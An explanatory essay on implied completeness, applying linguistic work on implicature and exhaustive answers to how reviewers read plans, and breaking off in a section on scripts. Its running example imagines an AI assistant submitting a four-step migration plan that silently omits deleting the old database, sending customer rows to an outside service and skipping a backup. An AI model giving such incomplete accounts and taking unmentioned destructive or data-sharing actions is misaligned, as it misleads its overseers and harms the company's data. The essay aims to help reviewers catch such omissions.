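# Implied completeness: when readers take steps missing from a plan as steps that will not happen

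## What a list of steps says and what it implies

Implied completeness is the impression that a list leaves nothing out, even though nobody has said it is complete. It matters when one party writes down what it will do and another decides whether to allow it, such as when an engineer files a change request, a builder sends a schedule of works, or an AI agent submits a plan before it acts on a live system. The plan author is the person or AI system that writes the plan, and the reviewer is the person or system that reads it and approves or rejects it. An unlisted step is an action or side effect that the plan does not mention, whether or not it happens.

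The theory that explains how readers treat unlisted steps comes from pragmatics, the study of how people use a sentence's meaning to work out what the speaker meant. The theory's founders worked with conversations and made-up stories, so applying it to plans relies on analogy rather than tests with reviewers.

### The database plan

Suppose that a company asks an assistant to move its customer database to a new server. The assistant submits four steps for approval:

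1. Copy the tables to the new server.
2. Compare row counts.
3. Point the application at the new server.
4. Run the tests.

Every line of the plan is true, and the assistant will do all four things in that order. The plan doesn't mention that the assistant will also open a network connection to the new server, delete the old database, and send sample rows to an outside service, or that it won't make a backup.

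A reviewer can interpret an omission from a plan in several ways. She may conclude that nothing will happen to the old database, since a deletion would surely have been on the list. But she will assume that the assistant will make a network connection, even though the plan doesn't mention one, because nobody copies tables to another machine without connecting to it. Linguists call this filling-in of unmentioned details with what normally happens *stereotypical enrichment*. She may also treat a matter as open, thinking that perhaps the assistant has not decided what to do with the old server and that she ought to ask. She will not notice some omissions at all. If it never occurs to her that customer rows might leave the company, she approves the plan without any belief about whether they will.

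| Unlisted step | What happens | How the reviewer probably takes the silence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a connection to the new server | It happens | It will happen as usual | Correct |
| Delete the old database | It happens | It will not happen | Wrong |
| Send sample rows to an outside service | It happens | She does not think about it | No belief to correct |
| Make a backup | It does not happen | It will happen as usual | Wrong |

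She wrongly assumes that there will be no deletion because she takes the list as complete, and she wrongly assumes that there will be a backup because she takes the same list as incomplete. No blanket rule would have prevented both mistakes. If she had assumed that nothing unlisted would happen, she would have been right about the backup and wrong about the other three. If she had assumed that whatever is usual would happen, she would have been right about the connection and wrong about the backup, and her answer on the deletion would have depended on what her company usually does with old databases.

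The third column of the table is guesswork about an imaginary reader. Noveck and Sperber point out in *The why and how of experimental pragmatics* that most evidence in pragmatics has the same weakness, because theorists consult their intuitions about made-up speakers and hearers to guess how people would understand an utterance. These educated guesses are generally good but can be wrong.

### Saying and implicating

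In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Paul Grice (1975) distinguishes what a speaker says, which stays close to the conventional meaning of the words, from what the speaker *implicates*, or conveys without saying. Hearers work out an implicature by assuming that the speaker is cooperative. In one of Grice's examples, two people are talking about a friend who has started work at a bank. One asks how he is getting on, and the other replies that he likes his colleagues and has not been to prison yet. The second speaker has said that the friend has not been to prison, but has implicated something more, perhaps that he is the sort to give in to temptation.

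As Grice observes, what someone says may be true while what he implicates is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* gives the example of Barb, who is asked whether she is going to a party and answers that she has to work. If she does have to work but knows that she will go to the party anyway, she has misled the questioner without lying. The database plan can mislead in the same way. The assistant said that it would copy, compare, repoint and test, but it didn't say that it would do only those things.

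Strictly, Grice's term "implicature" covers only what people convey by saying something. The encyclopedia puts what people express by keeping quiet in a neighbouring category. A plan that omits steps still counts as saying something, because the reviewer reasons from the four steps the assistant did give.

Grice argues that hearers can work out implicatures because talk normally has a shared purpose, and each participant expects the others to contribute what that purpose requires at that stage. He calls this the cooperative principle and divides it into maxims. The two maxims of quantity say that speakers should give as much information as the exchange currently requires, and no more. The maxim of relation says that contributions should be relevant. Under the maxims of quality, speakers should not assert what they believe to be false or lack evidence for, and under those of manner, they should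 be clear, brief and orderly. Grice compares the quantity maxims to helping with a car repair. If the job needs four screws at this point, the helper should hand over four, not two or six.

In a plan, the two quantity maxims give an author different reasons for leaving something out. The first requires enough information, so an author who follows it leaves out a deletion because there will be no deletion. Under the second, which requires no more information than needed, the author leaves out the network connection because mentioning it would waste the reviewer's time. So even an honest and careful author omits both steps that will not happen and steps that obviously will. The reviewer has to tell the two kinds apart without any indication in the plan's four lines.

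Grice was unsure about the maxim against giving too much information. He allowed that extra information might merely waste time, and that the demand for relevance might already rule it out. But he also thought it could mislead hearers, who may look for some special point in it. A reviewer who finds "open a connection to the new server" on a short plan might well wonder what is unusual about that connection.

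Some failures to follow a maxim are easier to see than others. In Grice's best-known case, a teacher writes a testimonial for a pupil applying for a philosophy job, and says only that the pupil's English is excellent and his attendance regular. The teacher knows the pupil's work and knows that the reader wants to hear about it, so the reader concludes that the pupil is no good at philosophy. The teacher wants the reader to notice the omission. A speaker may also opt out openly, by saying that his lips are sealed. Or he may face a clash between maxims, as when someone says that a friend lives "somewhere in the South of France", which is too little information, because he knows no more. Finally, a speaker may violate a maxim quietly, in which case, Grice writes, he "will be liable to mislead". The database plan is a quiet violation because its four sensible migration steps look complete, whereas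 anyone can see that the testimonial leaves out philosophy.

### From "some" to a list of steps

The best-studied implicature of quantity involves the word "some". In 1865 John Stuart Mill remarked that if he told a man he had seen some of the man's children that day, the man might justifiably infer that he had not seen them all. The words do not mean this, but a speaker who had seen them all would most likely have said so. Linguists call this a *scalar implicature* because "some" and "all" form a scale of strength. If "I saw all of them" is true, so is "I saw some of them", but the reverse does not hold. A speaker who picks the weaker word suggests that the stronger one does not apply. He would contradict himself if he added "in fact, none of them", but he can take back the suggestion by adding "in fact, all of them". *Quantity matters* (van Tiel, 2014) shows this with a speaker who ate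 some of the cookies, in fact all of them.

No item in the plan "copy, compare, repoint, test" can be swapped for a stronger word that would yield "and delete". Geurts, in *Quantity Implicatures*, uses a list to show that the word-swapping model is too narrow. Someone asks who is coming to the meeting and hears the names Albinoni, Boccherini and Corelli. The questioner may well conclude that nobody else is coming, yet no substitution of one word for another produces that conclusion. Geurts proposes that the hearer considers what the speaker believes. The speaker presumably doesn't believe that more than three people are coming, because then he would have said so.

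The stronger alternative to a list of names is thus the same list with one more name, and for a plan it is the same list with one more step. The longer plan entails the shorter one, as "all" entails "some", since an author who will carry out five steps will also carry out any four of them. But while every English speaker knows "all" as the alternative to "some", the reviewer has to get "delete the old database" from her knowledge of migrations. If that step does not occur to her, she cannot infer that it will not happen.

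Alternatives of this kind are not very unusual, according to the linguist Julia Hirschberg, whose view Katsos and Cummins report. She treats word scales as a conspicuous but unexceptional part of a large family of relations, which also includes part and whole. Verbuk (2011), in *Acquisition of Scalar Implicatures*, follows Hirschberg and includes the stages of a task, such as writing a letter and then sending it. A person who says she has written the letter can suggest that she has not sent it, provided that the context makes sending salient. Similarly, someone whose job includes switching the application over can suggest that she has not yet done so by saying "The tables are on the new server".

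Verbuk also tested forty children between four and seven on such inferences. In her stories, a tiger gives other animals tasks, and the child decides whether each animal has earned a jewel for succeeding or only a consolation card. The children drew the expected inference about 3.9 times out of six in stories about parts and wholes, such as a house and its kitchen, but fewer than three times out of six in stories using word scales such as "some" and "all". Young children can evidently use alternatives that come from knowledge of the world. However, Verbuk did not test the stages of a task, and her stories are very different from a migration plan.

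The same experiment also varied whether "not all" mattered to the task. In one story, the tiger needs all his crayons to draw a rainbow, and the monkey finds some of the crayons. In the matching story, the tiger just wants something to draw with, and the same sentence describes what the monkey finds. When "not all" made no difference to the task, the children inferred it in only nine of 240 stories. Inability may partly explain this, because the younger children also missed many inferences that did matter.

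Noveck and Sperber describe how a hearer can draw different conclusions from the same sentence, or none. In their example, Jane tells Henry that some of the guests have arrived. If his only job is to fetch the dessert once people start to appear, the number of guests is irrelevant, and he may not wonder whether all have come. If he is in the kitchen and hears this, he brings out the finger food. He pictures fewer than all the guests, but he may not rule out "all". If he had been wondering whether everyone was there, he concludes that they are not. If he had asked Jane whether everyone was there, he also thinks she meant him to draw that conclusion.

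Reviewers plausibly differ in the same way. A reviewer who worries only about downtime may not think about the old database. Another, who wants to be able to switch back if the new server fails, will read the four steps with that in mind and conclude that the old copy stays. If a reviewer had asked the assistant what it would do with the old copy and got the four steps as a reply, they would think the assistant had told them that the copy stays.

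A plan also differs from a sentence with "some" in it because the reviewer's conclusion that the old database survives does not come from any single line. Geurts gives a similar example in *Implicature as a Discourse Phenomenon*, a two-sentence story in which Jill opens a box containing five oranges and takes one out. Asked how many are left, people answer four, although Jill might have put the orange back, or Jack might have taken another just before her. They assume that no other action affected the contents of the box, and Geurts argues that this assumption comes from the telling of the whole story and from neither sentence alone. A list of steps works the same way, except that the events are still to come. The reviewer knows there is a database on the old server, sees four actions that leave it alone, and concludes that it will still be there at the end.

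### The inference, one step at a time

A reader gives a list an *exhaustive reading* when they take it as complete and understand that what it omits does not hold. Van Tiel sets out the reasoning behind such readings in five stages. The stages below are adapted to the deletion, with B(*x*) standing for "the author believes that *x* will happen".

1. The author gave a list of four steps. *Assumption: the list is the author's account of the work, and not an outline of its main stages.*
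2. The same list with "delete the old database" added would have been relevant and more informative. *Assumption: the author also saw the deletion as worth a line.*
3. So the author does not believe that it will delete the old database: ¬B(deletion). *Assumption: the author is cooperative and has not simply forgotten.*
4. The author has a view one way or the other: B(deletion) or B(no deletion). *This is the competence assumption, that the speaker knows whether the unmentioned alternatives are true.*
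5. So the author believes that it will not delete the old database: B(no deletion).

The fifth line follows from the third and fourth by logic alone. Everything else needs support from outside the plan. Van Tiel's chain ends with the author's belief, but the reviewer wants to know what will happen to the database, so she also needs that belief to be correct. An assistant may sincerely intend to leave the old copy alone and still run a migration tool that removes it.

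The demand for relevance fails more easily than it seems to. *Explaining quantity implicatures* gives the example of a man who says that he has two children. Normally he conveys that he has no more than two, but if the question is whether he has at least two for tax purposes, his answer leaves open whether he has more. Likewise, if the reviewer had asked only how the assistant would verify the copy, the row counts and the tests would answer her and leave open what would happen to the old database. A plan's writer can also misjudge what a reader will need. Grice remarks that people often give information, like money, without knowing how the recipient will use it. An assistant that regards deletion as routine cleanup may leave it out for the same reason that it leaves out the network connection.

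A subtler difficulty is explaining which alternative the reader excludes. *Interface Strategies* (2006) raises it for numbers. From "Max has three children", hearers conclude that he does not have four. "Exactly three" would also have been more informative than "three", but nobody concludes that Max does not have exactly three, so something must keep that alternative out of the reasoning. Plans raise the same problem. The assistant could have added "delete the old database" or "leave the old database in place", and either addition would have been relevant and informative. A reviewer who reasoned from the absence of each would conclude that the assistant believes neither, which leaves open whether the database will be deleted.

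For "some", many theorists solve the problem by treating the scale as part of the vocabulary, but no vocabulary contains a scale for deleting databases. Readers presumably settle on "it will not be deleted" because of a convention about plans: authors list what they will do, because the things they will not do are endless. The convention is sensible, but when a step is standard practice, people may expect it to be mentioned only if the author plans to skip it. The reviewer who counted on a backup was following this second convention, and the assistant was not.

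Assuming cooperation is only one way to explain an omission. Van Tiel treats an implicature as an inference to the best explanation, in which the hearer settles on the speaker's most probable intention given what was said. The man who says a friend is somewhere in the South of France may not know the town, may not recall it at the moment, may think the answer good enough, or may be unwilling to say more. The same four explanations could apply to the missing deletion, but they affect the reviewer's reasoning differently. If the assistant has not yet decided whether to delete the old database, she is right that it does not believe it will, and goes too far only in concluding that it believes it will not. If it forgot to list the deletion, thought it too obvious to mention, or did not want her to see it, then it expects to delete the database, and her reasoning fails before she reaches the assumption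 of competence.

Mill had already noticed the need for competence. He wrote that the inference about the children holds only if we assume the speaker must have known whether he had seen them all. If that is in doubt, the hearer should draw only the weaker conclusion. The encyclopedia gives an example in which even the wording supports the weaker conclusion. Gina is asked whether she knows if all athletes smoke. She replies that some do, and her listener takes her to mean that she does not know about the rest.

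The same five stages would have led the reviewer to conclude, correctly, that the assistant would not make a backup. A list that included "make a backup" would have been longer and more informative. The assistant knew its own intentions and did not give that list, so it did not intend to make a backup. The reviewer did not reach this conclusion because she assumed a backup was too ordinary to list, as she had correctly assumed about the network connection.

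## Work out which question the list answers

The reviewer reasoned that a line about deleting the old database would have been relevant, so its absence meant the database would survive. But whether the line would have been relevant depends on what the four steps are meant to cover. A deletion belongs in a list of everything the assistant will do, but not in a list of the steps that get the application running on the new server, because the application runs equally well whether or not the old copy exists. A list is therefore complete only as an answer to some question. Linguists call the explicit or implicit question that people take a statement to answer the *question under discussion*.

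*Pragmatic Meaning and Non-monotonic Reasoning* (Schulz and van Rooij, 2005) gives an example in which the same answer supports different conclusions depending on the question behind it. Mr Smith asks one of his employees, "Who was at the meeting yesterday?" and the employee replies, "John and Mary." If both know that Mr Smith is asking about his own staff, he will conclude that none of his other employees attended. If both know that he is worried about rival companies, he will conclude that John and Mary were the only people from those companies there. In either case, he learns nothing about whether anyone outside the group he is asking about attended.

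### Keeping the smallest situations

In 1984 Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof proposed a precise rule for reading an answer as complete, which Schulz and van Rooij restate in terms of possible situations. Suppose that Ann asks who passed the examination and Bob answers "John and Mary". The question's predicate, P, is "passed the examination". To read the answer exhaustively, Ann does the following:

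1. She takes every situation that she considers possible.
2. She drops those in which Bob's answer is false, such as any in which Mary failed.
3. She compares the rest in pairs. Situation *v* is smaller than situation *w* if they agree on everything except who passed, and the people who passed in *v* are some but not all of those who passed in *w*.
4. She keeps each situation for which there is no smaller one.

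In symbols, [A] is the set of situations in which the answer A is true, and *v* <ₚ *w* means that *v* is smaller than *w* with respect to P:

exh(A, P) = {*w* ∈ [A] : there is no *v* ∈ [A] with *v* <ₚ *w*}

Ann rules out a situation in which John, Mary and Peter all passed, because there is an otherwise identical one in which only John and Mary passed.

Suppose the reviewer takes the database plan to answer "What will the assistant do?" and three things are open: whether it will delete the old database, share sample rows with an outside service, and make a backup. Each may happen or not, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 situations. The four listed steps happen in all eight, so the plan is true in each. All three open steps are things the assistant might do, so the situation with none of them is smaller than each of the other seven, and the reviewer keeps only that one.

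Suppose instead that she takes the plan to answer "What changes in the production database?", meaning the live database on the old server. Deleting the database would change it, but sharing rows or making a backup only reads from it. Two situations that differ in whether data is shared now differ in something other than P, so neither is smaller than the other. She can still drop every situation with a deletion, because there is a smaller one that differs only in having no deletion. Four situations are left, and in two of them customer rows leave the company.

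| Deletion | Data sharing | Backup | "What will the assistant do?" | "What changes in the production database?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Kept | Kept |
| No | No | Yes | Dropped | Kept |
| No | Yes | No | Dropped | Kept |
| No | Yes | Yes | Dropped | Kept |
| Yes | No | No | Dropped | Dropped |
| Yes | No | Yes | Dropped | Dropped |
| Yes | Yes | No | Dropped | Dropped |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Dropped | Dropped |

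In the example, the assistant deletes the database, shares the rows and makes no backup. The reviewer rules out this situation whichever question she thinks the list answers. If she thinks it answers "What will the assistant do?", she is wrong about both the deletion and the sharing. If she thinks it answers "What changes in the production database?", she is wrong only about the deletion, because she has drawn no conclusion about the sharing and would have to ask about it if she cared.

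Under this rule, the reviewer can still expect the assistant to open a network connection, although the plan does not list one. If copying tables to another machine requires a connection in every situation she considers possible, the smallest of those situations includes the connection. Groenendijk and Stokhof's original version would go wrong here. It compares sets of actions without checking that each set could occur, so it would count the four steps with no connection as smaller than the four steps with one. Because the smaller set never occurs, she would have to drop every situation. Schulz and van Rooij point out the same difficulty in answers about groups of people, and they avoid it by comparing whole situations.

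### The link to circumscription

In 1980 the computer scientist John McCarthy introduced *predicate circumscription*, a way of drawing everyday conclusions without listing every possible exception. Schulz and van Rooij illustrate the problem with computers thrown out of a window. Anyone can predict that they will smash on the street, but in classical logic the prediction needs extra premises: that gravity will keep working, that the computers will not grow wings, and so on without end. McCarthy replaces all of these with one assumption, that nothing abnormal is the case unless the premises include it. The circumscription of a predicate P relative to a sentence A is:

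Circ(A, P) = A ∧ ¬∃P′ (A[P′/P] ∧ P′ ⊂ P)

In words, A is true, and no smaller set P′ could replace P and leave A true. If P is the question's predicate and A is the answer, this is roughly Groenendijk and Stokhof's rule. Schulz and van Rooij credit Johan van Benthem with noticing the parallel in 1989. Under both rules, the reader treats anything unstated as false, as programmers do under the closed-world assumption in planning languages.

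Conclusions reached in this way are *non-monotonic*, meaning that new information can overturn them without contradicting anything already said. A reviewer who reads the four steps as a complete list concludes that there will be no backup. If the assistant then adds a backup step, she has to give up that conclusion, even though the original four lines are still true.

Circumscription also helps to explain why the reviewer expected a backup but no deletion. If she had assumed as few *actions* as possible, she would have expected neither. Her beliefs fit those of a reader who assumes as few *abnormal events* as possible. At a company that normally keeps its old databases and makes backups, such a reader expects the database to survive and the backup to happen, because skipping the backup would be abnormal. She may well have applied this one rule to both steps, whereas the plan's author would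 have expected her to assume as few actions by the assistant as possible.

The wording of a line also affects how much a reader can rule out. If the answer to "Who passed?" is "three students", people conclude that no more than three did. "At least three students" sets no upper limit, though it can still suggest that nobody except students passed. "Most students" suggests that some failed, but plain "students" doesn't. Similarly, "delete temporary tables" leaves open whether the assistant will delete all of them, but suggests it won't delete any other kind of table.

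Negative answers work differently. Under Groenendijk and Stokhof's rule, "not John" would mean that nobody passed, which is plainly wrong. Most people Schulz and van Rooij consulted took the speaker to know nothing more about who passed. A reviewer who reads "the assistant will not touch the billing tables" should therefore be slow to conclude anything about the other tables.

### Questions that call for one item

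Not every question calls for a complete list. Moyer and Degen contrast two questions in *Who thinks wh-questions are exhaustive?* People would most naturally answer "Who came to the party?" with a full list of guests, but one nearby café is enough to answer "Where can I find coffee?" Linguists call these the *mention-all* and *mention-some* readings. The asker's purpose can change the reading. A tourist wants one café, but a food journalist writing about the local cafés wants them all.

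Schulz and van Rooij use a small calculation to explain why people read nothing into an incomplete answer to a mention-some question. Ann needs a light and only has to know one person to ask. Either John has one, or Mary has one, or both do. If these three situations are equally likely, whichever person she asks has a light in two of them, so her chance of success is 2/3. When Bob says "John", her chance rises to 1, as it would have if he had said "John and Mary". The longer answer would have been no more useful to her, so she can't infer anything from his leaving Mary out.

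A reviewer might similarly ask how the assistant could restore service if the new server failed. One workable method may be all she needs, so if the assistant replies that it could switch back to the old server, she shouldn't conclude that there is no backup.

Many linguists have assumed that questions call for complete answers unless the wording indicates otherwise. Moyer and Degen tested this on 995 questions from Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations. They recruited 660 people online and showed them questions with the ten preceding lines of dialogue. For "Where have you skied?", participants divided 100 points among the possibilities that the speaker wanted to know about every place, a place, the place, or something else.

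Overall, participants favoured "the", which suggests that many everyday questions have only one answer. They showed no general preference for "every" over "a". For "what" questions, they slightly favoured "every", rating "a" an estimated 0.04 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. They tended to favour "a" for "how", "why" and "when" questions, and neither for "who" and "where" questions.

Ratings depended heavily on the topic. "Every" received an average of 0.86 when someone asked what was in a casserole, while "a" received 0.63 when someone asked a computer expert for a good, inexpensive brand. Verbs such as "can" also shifted ratings towards "a" in questions with "what", "how", "why" and "when". Moyer and Degen report the same effect for "who", although the p-value was 0.09.

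These ratings are about what askers wanted in casual conversation, not what people conclude from the answers. But they suggest that a reviewer who asks "How can we move this database?" should not assume she has asked for a full list of actions. "What will you do to this database?" is probably safer, though Moyer and Degen's evidence for that is weak.

### How people judge incomplete answers

*Exhaustivity in single bare wh-questions*, by Fekete, Schulz and Ruigendijk, reports experiments in which native German speakers rated how fitting a pupil's answers to a teacher were, from 1 (very bad) to 6 (very good). Each question was about a picture of a family in a garden, such as "Who is fishing in the garden?" In the first experiment, with 134 participants, three family members were doing the activity the question asked about. Complete answers to plain "who" questions averaged 5.90, and answers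 that left out one person averaged 4.06.

The second experiment had 307 participants and four people doing the activity. It gave these averages:

| What the teacher said | All four named | Three named | One named |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Who is fishing?" | 5.88 | 4.33 | 2.93 |
| "Who all is fishing?" | 5.88 | 3.97 | 2.02 |
| "Name some people who are fishing" | 5.68 | 5.27 | 2.81 |

Leaving one person out of an answer to "who" made it worse, but most people did not treat it as a bad answer. Fekete and colleagues judged the gap between 4.33 and 3.97 too small to matter linguistically, so on their measure people treated "who" much like "who all" when only one person was missing. Participants disagreed much more about answers with a single name. About 20% consistently accepted such answers to plain "who" questions, and half consistently rejected them.

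A classroom exercise probably encourages people to expect full answers. The participants could also see the picture, so they knew whom the pupil had left out. A reviewer approving a plan does not know which steps are missing. So the German ratings are better evidence of how people would judge the list after seeing what the assistant did in the migration.

The stakes can also affect how complete an answer has to be. For *(Non-)exhaustivity in embedded questions*, Moyer and Syrett recruited 318 people online and gave them stories in which several characters answer the same question. In one story, health inspectors are looking for contaminated oysters. Five restaurants have each bought between one and ten crates from the affected area. One inspector might name all five, another only the largest buyer, and another the two smallest. Participants then decided which inspectors knew where to look.

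When health or lives were at risk, participants generally preferred complete answers, but they accepted answers naming the top two items about as often as complete ones. When a newcomer just wanted good coffee, they preferred answers naming the best one or two cafés to answers naming every café with any merit. Partial answers naming the lowest-ranked items did worse than those naming the highest-ranked.

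If reviewers are similar, a plan that covers only the two largest risks may satisfy them even when the stakes are high, and its author may also think it a good answer. It would be if the question was where to look first, but a reviewer who reads it as a list of every risk will wrongly rule out the smaller ones.

### What changes when the question changes

*Pragmatic inferences are QUD-sensitive* (Ronai and Xiang, 2020) describes an experiment by Zondervan and colleagues in which the answer was always "Some pizzas were delivered". After the question "Were some pizzas delivered?", people inferred 7% of the time that not all had been delivered. After "Were all pizzas delivered?", they did so 43% of the time.

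In Ronai and Xiang's main experiment, 90 people read exchanges between Anne, who can't see a picture, and Bob, who can. In the critical cases, Bob said "Some of the shapes are blue" when all five were blue. This is literally true, so participants who rejected it as a poor answer had presumably taken "some" to mean "some but not all". In other cases, Bob said "It is the square that is blue" when the picture had two shapes, both blue. Rejecting this answer meant taking Bob to mean that nothing else was blue, which is closer to what a reviewer does with a list of steps.

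The percentages below are calculated from Ronai and Xiang's statistical estimates.

| Bob's answer | Anne's question | Answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| "Some of the shapes are blue" | "Are there any blue shapes?" | 49% |
| | "What color are the shapes?" | 62% |
| | "Are all shapes blue?" | 74% |
| "It is the square that is blue" | "Are there any blue shapes?" | 58% |
| | "Which shape is blue?" | 56% |
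| | "Are both shapes blue?" | 87% |

Response times also depended on the question. After "Are there any blue shapes?", participants took about 0.4 seconds longer to reject "some" for five blue shapes than to reject a plainly false answer. After "Are all shapes blue?", they showed no measurable delay. Ronai and Xiang conclude that drawing such an inference takes extra time when the question doesn't support it.

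Before the main experiment, 40 other people read Bob's answers, looked at the pictures and guessed what Anne had asked. For "Some of the shapes are blue", the guesses fell into thirteen types. Among people who saw five blue shapes, 42% of guesses were that Anne had asked what color the shapes were, 25% that she had asked whether any were blue, and only 6% that she had asked whether all were. So people can reconstruct different questions from the same answer, and the main experiment shows that those differences affect what readers infer. A reviewer who receives a plan she did not ask for has to make the same kind of guess, without a picture to help her.

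### Reasoning or grammar

Linguists disagree about where exhaustive readings come from. Geurts argues that hearers reach them by reasoning about what the speaker would otherwise have said. Gennaro Chierchia, Danny Fox and Benjamin Spector argue that a sentence can contain a silent grammatical element that works much like "only". On their account, "the assistant will copy, compare, repoint and test" can mean "the assistant will *only* copy, compare, repoint and test".

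Their best argument concerns inferences that arise inside part of a sentence. People generally dislike an "or" when one side already covers the other. "Max was born in Paris or in France" sounds odd because anyone born in Paris was born in France. But "the assistant will archive some or all of the log tables" sounds fine, even though archiving all of them also means archiving some. This makes sense if "some" already means "some but not all" before "or all" is added. A silent "only" attached to "some" can produce that meaning. Reasoning about the whole sentence cannot, because the speaker has said outright that the assistant may archive all the tables.

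Schulz and van Rooij deal with a related case, "John or Mary or both", without a silent "only". They propose that an answer introduces the possibilities it mentions, and that a reader cannot then exclude any of them. This explains why nobody takes the answer to rule out "both", but not why "in Paris or in France" sounds so much worse.

The best argument on Geurts's side is that the inference depends on what the speaker knows. If the author may not know whether there will be a deletion, the reasoning account predicts only the weaker conclusion that Mill described, whereas a silent "only" yields "there will be no deletion" whatever the author knows. Defenders of the grammatical account can say that hearers choose between the readings with and without "only" by considering what the speaker is likely to know, but then they need much of Geurts's reasoning too.

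For simple lists, that reasoning may be enough. Schulz and van Rooij show that Grice's principles, plus the assumption that the speaker is as well informed as the answer allows, lead to the same conclusions as the smallest-situation rule. Their result applies to answers without words such as "perhaps", and to hearers who have no prior information on the matter. Reviewers usually have plenty of prior information, so the conclusions may match less closely for them.

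Ronai and Xiang deliberately set this dispute aside, and their experiments don't settle it. The question could influence how hearers reason or whether they read the sentence with a silent "only". Both accounts can lead the reviewer to the same conclusion about a simple list, but they differ over what is wrong with the list when the deletion happens. Geurts's account makes the list true but misleading, while Chierchia, Fox and Spector's also gives it a false reading, though the list's author could claim to have meant the true one.

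### Finding the question behind a plan

None of these researchers studied plans, so the advice here is reasoned from their work on questions and answers and is untested with reviewers.

The reviewer can look for the question in the request that led to the plan, or in the plan's title. If there is neither, she can write down the question she has been assuming and check each line against it. In the database plan, comparing row counts changes nothing in the production database, so the assistant was probably not answering "What changes in the production database?" All four lines fit both "What will you do to get the application onto the new server?" and "What will you do?", but only the second question calls for any mention of the old copy. The reviewer therefore can't tell from the plan alone whether the missing deletion means anything, and she should ask.

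The reviewer also needs to know how detailed the list is meant to be. In one of Schulz and van Rooij's examples, Ann asks Bob how far he can jump and he says five metres. If she wants a precise figure, she will conclude that he can't jump a centimetre further, but if she wants a rough idea, she will conclude only that he can't jump six metres. In a plan, "Copy the tables" might stand for hundreds of commands. If the plan lists only main stages, the reviewer can infer that there are no other main stages, but not that there are no other commands within them. Deleting a temporary file is clearly too small a step to appear in the database plan. Deleting the whole database seems large enough to be listed, but the assistant may regard it as the last part of pointing the application at the new server. The reviewer can find out by asking what each line includes.

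Side effects need a separate question, because a complete list of actions may not be a complete list of their consequences. Suppose the tests in step 4 send the sample rows to the outside service. The sharing is part of a listed step, so even a reader who is certain there is no fifth step can't rule it out. A reader who asks "What else will you do?" might get the honest answer "nothing", but asking "What data will leave our systems during these steps?" would cover the sharing.

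Some features of a plan suggest that its author and reviewer have different questions in mind. One line may cover an afternoon's work and the next a single command, which makes it hard to tell how large an unlisted step could be. Every line may concern the new server when the reviewer is worried about the old one. Or the plan may be almost all checks, as it would be if the author had been explaining how to verify the migration.

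The author's reply to a question about a missing step is often the clearest sign of what the list covers. If the author says "that's just cleanup" or "that isn't part of the migration", the author never meant the list to include that kind of step. The reviewer should then reconsider every other step she had ruled out because the list omitted it. If deleting the database counts as cleanup, revoking accounts or removing old logs might too.

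It helps to ask the author, "Is this everything you will do to either server, or only what it takes to get the new one running?" An author asked only "Is the plan complete?" can truthfully say yes and mean only that it lists every step needed to get the new server running.

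## Separate routine steps from surprising ones

Even if the author confirms that the four steps are everything it will do to either server, the reviewer will rightly expect a network connection. If she reads the list as complete, she infers that an unlisted step won't happen, whereas stereotypical enrichment leads her to infer that it will happen as usual. Linguists have disagreed since at least the early 1980s about which inference should take precedence.

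### Two opposing principles

Grice had already noticed this problem in uses of the word "a". If someone says that a man went into a house yesterday, hearers assume that the house was not the man's own, because otherwise the speaker would have said "his house". But if a man says that he broke a finger yesterday, hearers assume that the finger was his.

Atlas and Levinson (1981), in *It-clefts, informativeness and logical form*, proposed a principle of informativeness that covers cases like the finger example. When a sentence can be taken in several ways, the hearer picks the most informative one that fits what speaker and hearer already take for granted. "He broke one of his own fingers" is more informative than "he broke somebody's finger", and it fits what people know about broken fingers. Speakers, in turn, should not state what everybody already takes for granted. On this principle, "copy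 the tables to the new server" conveys that the assistant will copy all the rows, over the network, without changing the originals.

Reviewers can't tell from informativeness alone what happens to the old database, though, because "and delete the originals" and "and keep the originals" would both add information. They can only choose between them by judging which fits the assumptions they share with the author. That works for the network connection, but it fails when the author and the reviewer take different things for granted.

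Levinson later turned the contrast into rules of thumb, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defaults in Semantics and Pragmatics* lists. One is "What isn't said, isn't". It contrasts with another, "What is expressed simply is stereotypically exemplified". A third is that what people say in an abnormal way isn't normal. In his example, a speaker describes a set of toy blocks by saying "There's a blue pyramid on the red cube". The hearer concludes that there is no cone on the red cube, since the speaker could have mentioned one. She also concludes that the pyramid sits directly on the cube, although the speaker didn't say that either.

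In 1984 the linguist Laurence Horn reduced most of Grice's maxims to two principles that limit each other. Under the Q principle, speakers say as much as they can, so a hearer may conclude that anything they left out isn't true. Under the R principle, speakers say no more than they must, so a hearer may fill in what they left out.

### Which inference wins

When the rules clash, Levinson gives priority to "What isn't said, isn't", but he applies it only where the speaker has chosen from a small set of obvious alternatives, such as "some" and "all", or the cones, pyramids and cubes on the table.

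The database plan contains no such set, so under Levinson's ranking the reviewer should fill in the normal course of events throughout, the same habit that misled her about the backup.

The ranking gives a different result if the assistant has to submit its plan on a form with boxes such as "deletes data", "contacts outside services" and "makes a backup". The assistant is then choosing from a small, visible set, so the reviewer can take an empty box as a "no". Nobody appears to have tested this with reviewers, but it may be the most useful consequence of Levinson's rule for plans.

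Horn resolves the clash by pairing short, ordinary wording with ordinary situations and longer or odder wording with unusual ones. "Black Bart killed the sheriff" suggests that he did it directly, perhaps with a gun, while "Black Bart caused the sheriff to die" suggests something more roundabout. If silence counts as the shortest wording, readers should assume that unmentioned steps will happen in the normal way and that a step with its own line is somehow special.

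The first half of that prediction is too strong, because silence about a deletion conveys "delete as usual" only to a reader who already expects a deletion. The second half has experimental support, described below. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes mixed evidence on whether either inference is automatic. Experiments suggest that reasoning plays a larger role than linguists originally assumed, though some meanings may still be automatic.

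### How readers remember a routine

Psychologists use the word *script* for a person's knowledge of how a familiar activity goes. The script for visiting a doctor includes checking in, waiting, undressing for the examination and getting a prescription. *The Representation of Scripts in Memory* (Abbott, Black and Smith, 1985) describes how people use scripts to fill gaps in stories and to predict what comes next.

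In 1979 Gordon Bower, John Black and Terrence Turner tested for this filling-in with a memory experiment. Their stories ran about eight lines, and each mentioned only some of the roughly twenty actions in a script. Eighteen students read eighteen stories in ten minutes, spent twenty minutes on another task, and then had a minute per story to write down what they had read, word for word if possible.

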